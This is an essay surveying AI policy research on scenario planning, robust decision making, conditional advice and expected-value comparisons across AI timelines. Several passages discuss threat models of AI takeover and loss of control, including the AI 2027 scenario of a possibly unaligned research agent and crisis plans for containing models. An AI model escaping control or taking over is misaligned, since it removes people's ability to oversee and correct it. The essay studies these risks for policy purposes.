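In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set out the measures that passed. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The institute had earlier proposed a staff of 184. CAISI should have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, and should place some of its staff inside the AI companies. The institute also wants a consortium to develop verification technology that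 would let rival countries check how each uses its AI chips without seeing its secrets. The consortium would run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a data centre where others can verify every use.

An outsider could easily check whether any of this had happened. The list is strong evidence that measures chosen for low regret need not be weak.

It is less clear that all 23 are robust. The institute recommends tighter controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead over China. Narayanan and Kapoor list export controls among the non-proliferation measures they think reduce resilience, though in their reply to Thompson they call the existing chip controls modest and accept that reasonable people disagree about them. The institute tested its measures mainly against one uncertainty, whether automated AI research will arrive and prove dangerous.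 A measure can pass that test and still depend on a contested view of relations with China. In the Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026), panellists warned against treating competition with China as a simple or symmetric race.

The trade-off is real, but milder than the critics assert. Advice to "build government expertise" offends nobody in any scenario, but a particular budget for a particular agency already has opponents, and export controls have many more. Each added detail brings in another assumption about politics or technology, and some of these assumptions will be false in some scenarios. The reporting study shows that advice can include a good deal of detail before this happens, but there is a limit.

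An earlier RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggests that even broad categories of measures divide the experts. In January and February 2025, RAND researchers asked 24 American specialists to rate 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The specialists doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and their doubts grew from round to round. That supports the critics' claim that few measures pass, at least among these specialists. It also counts against the claim that the measures are already agreed, because the panel doubted most of them.

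### The critics' strongest cases

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, has the best examples of advice that sounds robust but achieves little. It describes "applause lights", proposals that mainly appeal to values nobody disputes, such as a call for the democratic, multinational development of very capable AI. A supporter who had to write down what happens next, country by country, might find that the proposal contains no plan, or might have to supply one. The two RAND prerequisites could fail the same test.

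The group's example about liability is more interesting because liability law is precise. In the group's own scenario for 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses a system called Agent-4 to do its AI research 50 times faster, without knowing whether the system is aligned. OpenBrain must either carry on and risk losing control of Agent-4, or shut it down and give up a two-month lead over a Chinese competitor. A 2026 law that made developers strictly liable, meaning liable for damage even without negligence, might have prevented some risky public releases earlier. It would hardly affect this decision, since a company that fears losing the race or control of its systems would worry less about a lawsuit.

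Most of the measures in the Common Ground essay fare a little better in the same story. Disclosure rules would let the government know that Agent-4 exists and that its makers doubt it. Whistleblower protection would help if the company hid those doubts. The ban on AI control of a technology company might apply directly, depending on how much Agent-4 decides by itself. But while these measures would bring the dilemma to the right people sooner, they wouldn't help the government decide what to do about a competitor two months behind.

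The AI Futures Project anticipates the reply that liability was never meant to solve that problem. Someone who worries mainly about malicious use can plausibly describe a scenario where courts still function and liability makes companies more careful. The group accepts this, and agrees that a measure may be worth having because it solves part of the problem. Liability would then be useful in some scenarios and more or less irrelevant in others, which makes it a reasonable candidate for robust advice. Like Clark's four measures, it may fall short in the most dangerous scenario but still have value.

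The group's members think the biggest risk of their method may be excessive attachment to one scenario, because a forecaster's best guess may still be unlikely and a very detailed story starts to seem more probable than it is. They therefore recommend policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and they plan to write several scenarios themselves.

The critics' best evidence for depth came from their own work. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and changed their current policy priorities. Verification technology is also among the Institute for Progress's low-regret recommendations. The critics are right that the detail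 mattered here, but close study of one future can lead to a measure that people with other expectations also find worth funding.

A fair comparison also requires checking whether advice built on one premise is any less generic. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about problems such as new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave all these problems to future AI systems and should start preparing now.

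Their suggestions for the present include norms for digital beings and space resources, better foresight, and more technically literate governments. The last two would fit into the Common Ground essay and are just as general. The norms are different, because few people would treat them as urgent without assuming very fast progress. Here that assumption raised new questions more than it produced detailed answers. A 61-page paper that covers everything from weapons to space has limited room for each subject, as does a short essay by two rival camps.

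One agenda can't settle the question, and MacAskill and Moorhouse set out to map a field, not to draft regulations. But if having to suit several scenarios made advice generic, their paper should have been much more specific than the robust lists. The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations are more specific than either. Writing for a particular government, with its agencies and budgets in mind, seems to affect how specific a text is at least as much as the number of scenarios considered.

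### Agreeing for different reasons

One defence of robust advice, whether or not it is detailed, is that people can agree on it for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorized agreement" when people accept the same rule or decision without sharing the reasons behind it. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still agree on a sentence. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose this approach for AI policy. They suggest that researchers who worry about near-term harms and those who worry about long-term ones cooperate on selected projects while keeping their separate views.

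The Common Ground essay is a good example of such an agreement. Kokotajlo can support whistleblower protection because an employee may be the only person able to reveal a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan can support it because powerful companies need oversight whatever their technology does. Neither has to convince the other before a legislature acts, which is a considerable advantage when their dispute may take years to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the differences in worldview to persist and think experts are unlikely to reach a consensus on AI risk. If they are right, measures that don't require a shared worldview are among the few that can attract support from both sides.

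People's reasons for supporting a policy matter again when somebody writes the details. Fist and colleagues describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026 that would also cover models used only inside a company. Among other things, it would require a report when a model demonstrates, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. To someone who expects an intelligence explosion, this may be the most important clause in the bill. Someone who thinks that harm comes from AI in everyday use would care more about cases like the hospital software that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. Both could vote for the bill and then disagree about where the regulator should send its inspectors.

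The essay has a similar gap over the ban on AI control of critical systems. *AI 2027* might support lifting the ban one day for a system that has proved trustworthy, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain a large part of what people do. The two sides agree on the ban until someone has to decide when it ends.

Such gaps are one reason to doubt that widely agreed measures are already in place. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor note that both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but say they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these. By August 2026, Congress had several bills before it. Besides the AI Incident Reporting Act, Fist and colleagues list the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which had been pending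 since May 2025. They say another measure, disclosure of the values and principles that companies train their models to follow, needs new legislation.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame the way American government works. Resilience requires Congress to legislate and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an executive order. Measures that both camps accept can therefore be harder to enact than measures that one camp opposes. This partly supports the critics, because if the obstacle is Congress, another paper arguing for transparency will achieve very little, however many scenarios it covers.

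But a measure that everybody supports may still need a lot of research. Verification technology is the clearest case. Fist and colleagues report that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on it, and that none of it is mature. Narayanan and Kapoor find that strikingly little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, because the existing database of incidents draws on news reports. CAISI would also need to know what level of risk should trigger action before it could write the guidelines the institute wants from it, and there is no consensus strategy for managing rapid improvement.

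The reporting study is this kind of work. Its author would not need to persuade Kokotajlo or Narayanan that developers should report accidents. The useful part would be deciding whether an internal model that suddenly doubles the speed of research counts as an incident, who must report it, and whether 72 hours is soon enough. Those questions have no generic answer, and a government would need them answered whether or not the model turned out to start an intelligence explosion.

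## How research can be specific and still cover several scenarios

The measures that both camps accept don't cover open releases of very capable models, because the right policy on them depends on the scenario. Researchers have at least three ways to give detailed advice on such questions without betting on one future. They can test a detailed plan against many futures and revise it wherever it fails, write different advice for different scenarios, or recommend measures that preserve a government's ability to choose later.

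### Repairing one plan in many futures

Planners often begin by estimating which scenario is most likely and then choose a plan for it. Robust decision making, the method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in 2003, begins with a concrete plan and looks for the conditions in which it fails. RAND's *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future*, a guide for American water managers, describes five steps:

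1. Together with the people who will decide, analysts list the uncertain factors, the possible actions, the measures of success and the relationships between them, which usually take the form of a computer model.
2. They run the plan through the model many times, each time with a different combination of assumptions. Each combination is one future.
3. They use statistical tools to find what the futures in which the plan does badly have in common.
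4. They compare the performance and cost of alternative plans.
5. They amend the plan, add futures that test it harder, and start again.

The emergency protocol is a small example, using invented figures. Suppose the first draft gives a company 30 days to report a sudden speed-up in its AI research, after which an official may halt the training run. The official may need 2 or 10 days to decide, the company may report the speed-up honestly or conceal it, and a halt may stop being useful 7, 30 or 180 days after the speed-up begins. These possibilities combine into 12 futures, and the protocol works in those where the report and the decision both come before a halt stops being useful.

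The draft works in only 2 futures, those with an honest company and 180 days to act. Cutting the deadline to 3 days makes it work in 5. Six of the seven remaining failures involve concealment, so the next amendment stations government inspectors inside the company to report within 3 days, whatever the company does. The protocol then works in 10 futures. Authorising the official in advance, so that a decision never takes more than 2 days, makes it work in the last two.

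The final protocol is much more specific than the draft, and the extra detail came from considering more futures, without anyone having to estimate how likely each one was. The analysis also shows that the protocol would still fail in any takeoff that leaves five days or less to act. However, the result depends on the list of uncertainties and on the rule for what counts as working. This example ignores false alarms and foreign competitors, and an analyst who included them might have to give up some of the amendments.

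### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River provides water and power to nearly 40 million people. In 2010, the seven American states that share it and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages it with them, began a study of its next 50 years. RAND's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes how the study used this method. Analysts created 23,508 futures by combining many possible sequences of streamflow, some from historical and prehistoric records and others from climate models, with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation. The bureau's planning model then simulated the rivers and 12 reservoirs month by month until 2060.

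One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Existing management missed this aim in many futures, and the analysts could describe those futures briefly. Arizona, California and Nevada are at risk if the river's long-term flow averages less than 15 million acre-feet a year and includes an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot covers one acre with water a foot deep.) These conditions had already occurred in the historical record. In the warmer climates that the models projected, even rain and snowfall slightly above the historical average would not prevent them.

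The participating states and other interested parties then put together four packages of measures, such as desalination, wastewater reuse, and water conservation by farms and cities. Each year in the simulation, a manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the streamflow of the previous five years, and began the next measure on the list whenever these fell below set thresholds.

One package emphasised reliable supply and another the environment. The inclusive package combined the two, and the common package contained only what they shared, much like the list that two opposed camps agreed on in Asterisk. The common package limited the cost, but also how much the states could reduce their risk. In futures with declining supply, the reliable and inclusive packages left the fewest years with a critically low Lake Mead, and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package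 cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year and protected the lake less well.

This supports the critics' view that measures acceptable to everyone tend to be weaker. But the study also gives good reason to doubt that breadth makes research generic, because it produced thresholds, prices and a list of works by examining thousands of futures. A study of one assumed climate might have produced equally precise figures, but it could not have shown the states under what conditions their plan would start to fail.

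RAND's guide also describes a study of the Pecos River in New Mexico, whose analysts simplified the work by choosing five scenarios in advance. Their results were easy to understand, but with so few scenarios it was hard to identify the thresholds that would help people decide. The five AI scenarios from the British Government Office for Science have the same limitation. A department could learn from them that a draft policy fails in Take-Off and works in Slow Burn, but not how fast progress has to be before it fails.

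### What AI governance uses instead of a model

The Bureau of Reclamation already had a simulation of its reservoirs. AI governance seems to have no comparable model of how a reporting duty changes what an AI developer does. Existing models cover only parts of the subject. RAND has published a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The outcome depends on whether competitors speed up, given the benefits they expect from arriving first and the risks they see. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing a temporary lead in AGI from one that reinforces itself. Both could help test a national strategy, but neither would be much help in deciding which accidents a company must report.

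A simple model can be enough. The RAND chapter on the Colorado River also describes a study of how clean energy technology spreads from advanced to emerging economies, which used a fairly simple model to test seven policies against 12 climate scenarios and 300 combinations of seven technological factors. No policy was robust in every future, but the study showed which uncertainties mattered most, including how easily clean energy can replace fossil fuels. However, the analysts could calibrate the climate part of their model against established climate models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a corresponding weakness in AI forecasting, which has few resolved forecasts to check itself against and little independent validation of its most influential models.

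The closest attempt to apply the method to AI governance replaces the simulation with human judgement. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked what a government must be able to do in a crisis. They chose four types of threat: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. For each type, they used three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether the harm is intended, to define eight kinds of scenario. They listed 65 government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For every pair of capability and scenario, raters judged whether the capability applied, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

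The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, because it ran out of working hours. The authors treat the rankings as tentative. In most rankings, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top whichever decision rule the team applied. The authors think a government could therefore act before deciding how much risk it is willing to take.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because most of the rules in the comparison require the same minimum score for effectiveness, so some agreement is built in. The ranking is very different under the rule that counts only capabilities able to stop the crisis by themselves. Mobilising institutions is rated useful in almost every scenario but meets this rule in only 4% of them, while containing the deployment of a model meets it in 32%, more than any other capability. The critics would expect widely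 useful capabilities to be rarely decisive, though 13 capabilities are too few to confirm that pattern.

More concretely, the pilot also found that the capabilities needed only in the worst scenarios all involved containing computing power, models, deployment or infrastructure. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government lacking any one of those 12 might fail. A minister could begin to act on these findings, although someone would still have to specify which official can cut off which data centre.

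Mengesha and his co-authors borrow the idea of testing across many futures but leave out the repeated repair of a plan, which was mainly responsible for the Colorado study's results. Each of their scenarios fits at least two of the British government's five AI scenarios, but most are closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn. As they note, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, and that imbalance skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

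### Advice that differs by scenario

Researchers can cover several scenarios by recommending one measure if a condition holds and another if it does not. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, does this for American strategy. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain powerful but limited and uneven, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

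Their advice really does differ from world to world. The table shows the four worlds in which China is racing.

| World | Main task for the United States | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Reach the frontier first and secure it, perhaps with a state effort like the Manhattan Project | As tight as the government can enforce |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Build up defences while keeping pace at the frontier | Useful for gaining time, but nearly useless if China has its own alternative to American computing technology |
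| Limited AI, hard to copy | Bring AI into wide use early, at home and among allies | Valuable, as long as they don't hinder American systems abroad |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own | Little benefit, and harmful in some extreme cases |

The essay also addresses the question that the common ground left out. If AI is limited and easy to copy, secrecy gains little, and it may be better to release safe versions of important systems openly. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, developers should guard their models almost like military secrets. The scheme helps explain why the Institute for Progress disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about export controls, since each view could be right in a different world.

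Sullivan and Feldman also list priorities that hold in most of the worlds: computing power, robotics and manufacturing, basic research, risk management, the spread of American systems abroad, and alliances. These are much more general than their advice for single worlds, where they name, for example, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry. Because both sets of advice come from the same essay, comparing them gives the critics better evidence than comparing reports by different people. But even the specific advice lacks detail. For the world that calls for a new Manhattan Project, they don't say whether the government should put all the work in one organisation or keep several laboratories competing.

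Another way to write conditional advice is to start with the plans and ask what would have to be true for each to succeed. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* does this for a monopoly by one country, a temporary halt, general resilience, international standards and a joint international project. Resilience works, for example, if defences improve faster than attacks and takeoff is slow enough for society to build them. The joint project works only if timelines are long enough to form a coalition and no outside country has a large lead. All five plans assume an intelligence explosion, so research that bets on one premise can still cover several scenarios within it.

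### Finding the right branch

Conditional advice is useful only if its readers can find out which condition holds. Experts are divided on one of the most important conditions, which is how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) reports a survey of more than 350 people about the world in 2035. Of these, 46% expected two or three such actors and 54% expected dozens. Only 10% chose a score near the middle of the scale. The survey's question is close to Sullivan and Feldman's question about copying, so officials who consulted these experts would have little idea which half of the matrix to use.

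A country's policy can also change its position. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would start racing almost immediately. The plan for a world without a race would then need to include most of the plan for a race. They also warn that China could race secretly, so Washington could be following the plan for no race when there was one.

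One remedy is to agree in advance on an event that triggers a change of plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for dropping the assumption of long timelines: AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own, and AI systems having substantially automated more than half of AI research. The second is already hard to apply. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which might suggest that the trigger is near, but the estimate doesn't measure what share of the research is automated. A regulator would have to define "substantially automated" and obtain the data before using the trigger.

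AI companies already use this kind of advice in if-then commitments, in which they promise particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues note that the companies set quite different thresholds and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a company has crossed its own. The reporting study would help here because its main product would be a rule for who has to supply the information. That rule would help governments act on conditional advice about almost any scenario.

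Even well-informed readers may choose the branch that matches what they already believe. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on an exercise in which participants worked through a scenario called Two Moonshots. They differed on how much it matters to reach AGI first, and that judgement determined how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI while making a crisis less stable. Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a breakthrough would give a lasting lead. Sullivan and Feldman would regard it as progress even if readers chose branches this way, because the readers would at least know what they were assuming.

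### Strategies that keep options open

Policymakers can avoid committing to one scenario too early by gaining time. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on preventing a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on leaving future decision makers as many options as possible, rather than trying to win the race to AGI or slow it.

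The idea comes from the Cold War, when both superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and still respond, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. For AI, the strategy requires the country to act now to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack or crisis doesn't disrupt progress, and to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival gains from AI. If a rival's lead offered no chance of a quick victory, both sides would have less reason to race or to fight.

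These preparations are specific enough to be expensive, and a government would pay for them in every scenario, even if AGI is decades away. They would also compete with frontier research for money and skilled people, which matters if being first brings an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The strategy does nothing to slow progress, so it leaves in place whatever danger comes from a country losing control of a system it built itself.

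In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives a reason to think the net cost is smaller. Jackson compares scenarios with different costs from AI accidents and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive one. If so, money spent on resilience would also help the country compete. The argument depends on accidents being frequent and costly enough for resilience to give that advantage, so it is stronger in some scenarios than in others.

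In the Colorado simulations, strategies that added measures when thresholds were crossed worked fairly well across the whole range of river flows, though some still built too little for the driest futures. They did better than doing nothing new, which caused the most regret when the river was low, and building everything at once, which caused the most when it was high. Later work by Bloom showed that triggers that acted earlier led to fewer failures but widened the range of possible costs.

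But planners can watch a river for decades, while someone watching for an intelligence explosion might have months. In one of Bloom's examples, a planner in 2012 gives a 25% chance to a severe decline in supply, which then happens. By 2040 the planner has ruled out normal conditions but is still not certain that the decline is severe. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they want continuous monitoring of several indicators. They also admit that if the shortest timelines are right, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend.

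Parikh's conditions for resilience also apply to the Rideout strategy. The strategy works if defences can keep up, which is much more likely in a slow takeoff than a fast one. So even a strategy meant to suit any course of AI depends on an assumption about how fast AI advances, though a weaker one than the emergency protocol's.

### More work and a later choice

Critics can reply that this takes much more work than preparing for one future. Completing the matrix that Mengesha's team began would take 2,080 judgements, one for each pairing of 65 capabilities with 32 scenarios, and each judgement involves up to five ratings. Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready to carry out in each of their eight worlds. They expect the questions that define those worlds to change, and if superintelligence came within reach, they might add one about whether it would be beneficial or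 dangerous. Each added yes-or-no question would double the number of plans.

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by Convergence Analysis, shows how quickly the number of scenarios grows. Three dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios, which a person can work through by hand. Convergence Analysis puts the practical limit at about four to six such variables. A study of European competition law had 486 combinations, so the researchers examined most of the variables one at a time. That saves work but hides how the variables interact. For instance, twenty years until AGI might be better than five if safety is hard, but worse if safety is easy and AGI would do a lot of good. Another study had 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations. The researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, but this brought back the predictions that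 scenario planning was supposed to avoid.

This work is starting to take less effort, though. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models to assign ratings from written assessments, and language models drafted most of the RAND report by Sarma's team under human direction. If AI can write and check eight plans with little more effort than one takes, the extra effort is a weaker objection to covering several scenarios. People with expertise still have to judge whether the plans are good, and a researcher who studies eight scenarios may understand each one less well than a specialist would.

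Critics also reply that these designs only postpone the choice, and the designs' proponents partly agree. Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others. If so, someone must decide which scenarios are more likely. Sullivan and Feldman tell policymakers to begin with the world they consider most likely, then hedge against the worst of the others.

Postponing the choice can still make it easier. In the Colorado study, the measures under consideration would probably be insufficient if a severe decline in supply had about a 30% chance, and the states would need more radical steps such as new prices or markets for water. Managers who disagree about whether the chance is 40% or 60% can therefore agree on what to do, because both are above 30%. Similarly, once the emergency protocol had been tested, the remaining question would be whether a takeoff that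 leaves five days or less is likely enough to justify a way of halting a training run without waiting for a report.

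## The expected-value case for betting on one scenario

Someone who knows which scenarios would defeat a plan still has to decide where to put effort. The case for betting on one scenario is that effort should go where its expected value is highest. That value is the scenario's probability multiplied by leverage, the good the effort would do if the scenario came true. An unlikely scenario can therefore deserve the most work if the work would do enough good there.

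The emergency protocol, project B in the earlier table, is worth 20 in a fast takeoff, for example. That scenario has a probability of only 25% but supplies 5 of the protocol's 5.9 units of expected value. If we lower that probability and keep the middle and slow scenarios in the same three-to-two proportion, the protocol remains the best of the three projects until the probability falls to about 21%, when the plan for an inspectorate overtakes it. So a researcher can reasonably choose the protocol while believing the odds are nearly four to one that nobody will need it. The threshold depends heavily on the protocol's value in a fast takeoff. If that value were 12 instead of 20, the probability would have to exceed 30% for the protocol to be the best choice.

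### Where the extra leverage might come from

Work on a definite scenario can be concrete. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American funder Open Philanthropy, describes one way to do this in his essay *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022). A nearcaster asks strategic questions about AI powerful enough to transform the world, assuming it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Somebody who nearcast the emergency protocol could name the companies, officials and laws involved, while somebody planning for 2045 would have to guess them. In a comment on Toby Ord's essay about timelines, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly says most people should focus on short timelines, partly because they can then think in "near mode" about a world they already know. Ord answers the comment in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

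But concrete plans go out of date. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that nine years earlier the field had neither large language models nor the transformer, the design they run on. By 2035, he suggests, other companies may lead, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. In the interview he adds that the longer the technology takes, the more likely national or international projects are to replace companies at the frontier. If they did, a protocol for ordering a company to halt a training run would be aimed at the wrong party. Nearcasting therefore makes the protocol a bet on the date as well as on the speed of takeoff, and a fast takeoff in 2040 would match the speed but not the date.

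A neglected scenario can also be the better bet, because the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more per head than the next few hundred. Suppose the good that a group does in a scenario grows with the logarithm of its size, so that one more person adds about 1/N when N people already work on it. Suppose 20 people are preparing for a fast takeoff, which has a 10% probability, and 200 for a slow one, which has a 50% probability. An extra person adds an expected 0.1/20 = 0.005 by preparing for the fast takeoff and 0.5/200 = 0.0025 by preparing for the slow one, so the less likely scenario is twice as good a choice. This advantage disappears once another 20 people start preparing for the fast takeoff.

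A researcher betting on one scenario has to know how many others are already working on it, which is hard to find out. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society all do too little about the possibility that AI transforms the world soon. He thinks the professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against it and may even be betting on it outright, though he admits that nobody can easily see their whole portfolio. Work on short timelines may therefore be neglected in the civil service but crowded in specialist AI safety organisations.

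Urgency is a reason to bet on one scenario that doesn't depend on how many researchers already work on it. In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that, other things equal, people should prioritise work on risks that might come early. More people will probably work on AI later and can help if it arrives late, but only today's researchers can help if it arrives early. He concluded that the field might be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though he considered them relatively unlikely.

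The reply is that some preparations for a late arrival also have to start now. Ord's example is a treaty to delay superintelligence. Leaders may be ready to sign one in ten years, but they are more likely to do so if somebody can offer a safer way of building AI in the meantime, such as the one the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is trying to develop. Without that work, the choice will look like one between dangerous AI and no AI. Early effort can also compound. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports that the effective altruism movement, which supports much work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six.

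### Hits-based giving

Some funders also use expected-value reasoning. In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that is more than 90% likely to fail. He suspected that a small number of enormous successes account for a large share of philanthropy's total impact and make up for many failures. Coefficient Giving, as the organisation is now called, illustrates the principle in its *Hits-Based Giving* with two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The organisation regards them as equally promising because both prevent 500 deaths on average.

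The example shows that a grant can be worth making even if it will probably fail, but not that betting on one scenario is worthwhile. Research succeeds only if its idea is right, someone acts on it, and its premise about the future is true, so the probabilities of these multiply. If the riskier grant also depended on a premise with a probability of 25%, it would prevent 125 deaths on average. To match the safe grant, it would need to prevent 20,000 whenever it succeeded.

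It is also unclear how often the hits arrive. The post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question. It describes a policy in which 90% of grants have no impact, whereas Karnofsky said only that he was open to funding work that was that likely to fail. Without a measured success rate, a funder can justify almost any run of failures by saying that a success is still to come.

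The successes that Ord describes also took a long time. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. About ten years ago, when he first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, Ord had to ask what the term meant. Governments now compete for people who work in the field. Ord is recalling projects that worked, and we hear less about movements that failed. Still, if large successes tend to need a decade to grow, skewed returns support betting on long timelines as much as on short ones.

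### Forethought's estimates for three dates

The most careful attempt to compare leverage across scenarios is Forethought's research note, published in January 2026. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is. The note distinguishes two ways of doing good. One is to make an AI takeover less likely, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to improve a future without a takeover, for instance by preventing a small group from seizing power with AI's help. The value of that work is the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover.

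A success is worth less if something else then goes wrong. Preventing an AI takeover in 2027 achieves little if a dictator takes control of the same technology a year later. The note therefore estimates how good the future would be without a takeover, as a fraction of roughly the best achievable future. Mia and Will each made this estimate by multiplying four probabilities.

| Chance of | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
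|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

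By Mia's estimates, the risk of extreme concentration, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, is lower if AI research is automated by 2035 than by 2027 or 2045. She gives China a 10% chance of an overwhelming lead for 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045, and assumes that such a lead would produce extreme concentration about half the time. She puts the chance of an American lead at 85%, 55% and 35%. The risk of a coup given an American lead falls from 22% to 10% and then 7%, because a slower takeoff gives institutions more time. The combined risk for 2027 is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. It falls to about 21% for 2035, then rises to about 27% for 2045, when the growing risk from China outweighs the shrinking risk of an American coup.

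Mia's value for 2035 is 1.29 times her value for 2027, and Will's is 1.54 times his. A researcher who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could lower it there by more than about 1.3 points using Mia's values, or 1.5 using Will's.

The comparison must then account for how likely each date is. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one would need to achieve 2.6 to 3.1 times as much risk reduction in 2027 to favour it. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is half as likely, as a reader of the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts might, should favour 2027 even if the achievable reduction there were a quarter smaller.

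The note concludes that well-informed researchers and policy specialists who can start at once plausibly pass the threshold and should focus on short timelines. It advises funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. If AI research becomes automated within two years, the field will probably be short of skilled people rather than money, because new organisations can't train enough staff or usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars that fast. A later date gives funders time to build up projects gradually. It also makes a slow takeoff more likely, and with it a period when funders could buy the labour of human-level AI researchers that people still control, which would be far easier to scale than hiring people.

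For work on improving a future without takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045. It can't tell whether such improvements become easier or harder with time, but it thinks humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives late, so the improvements are more likely to matter. This affects governance researchers in particular, because much of their work concerns coups, public debate or the distribution of power. Two colleagues who agree on every probability could therefore be right to prepare for dates 18 years apart if they work on different problems.

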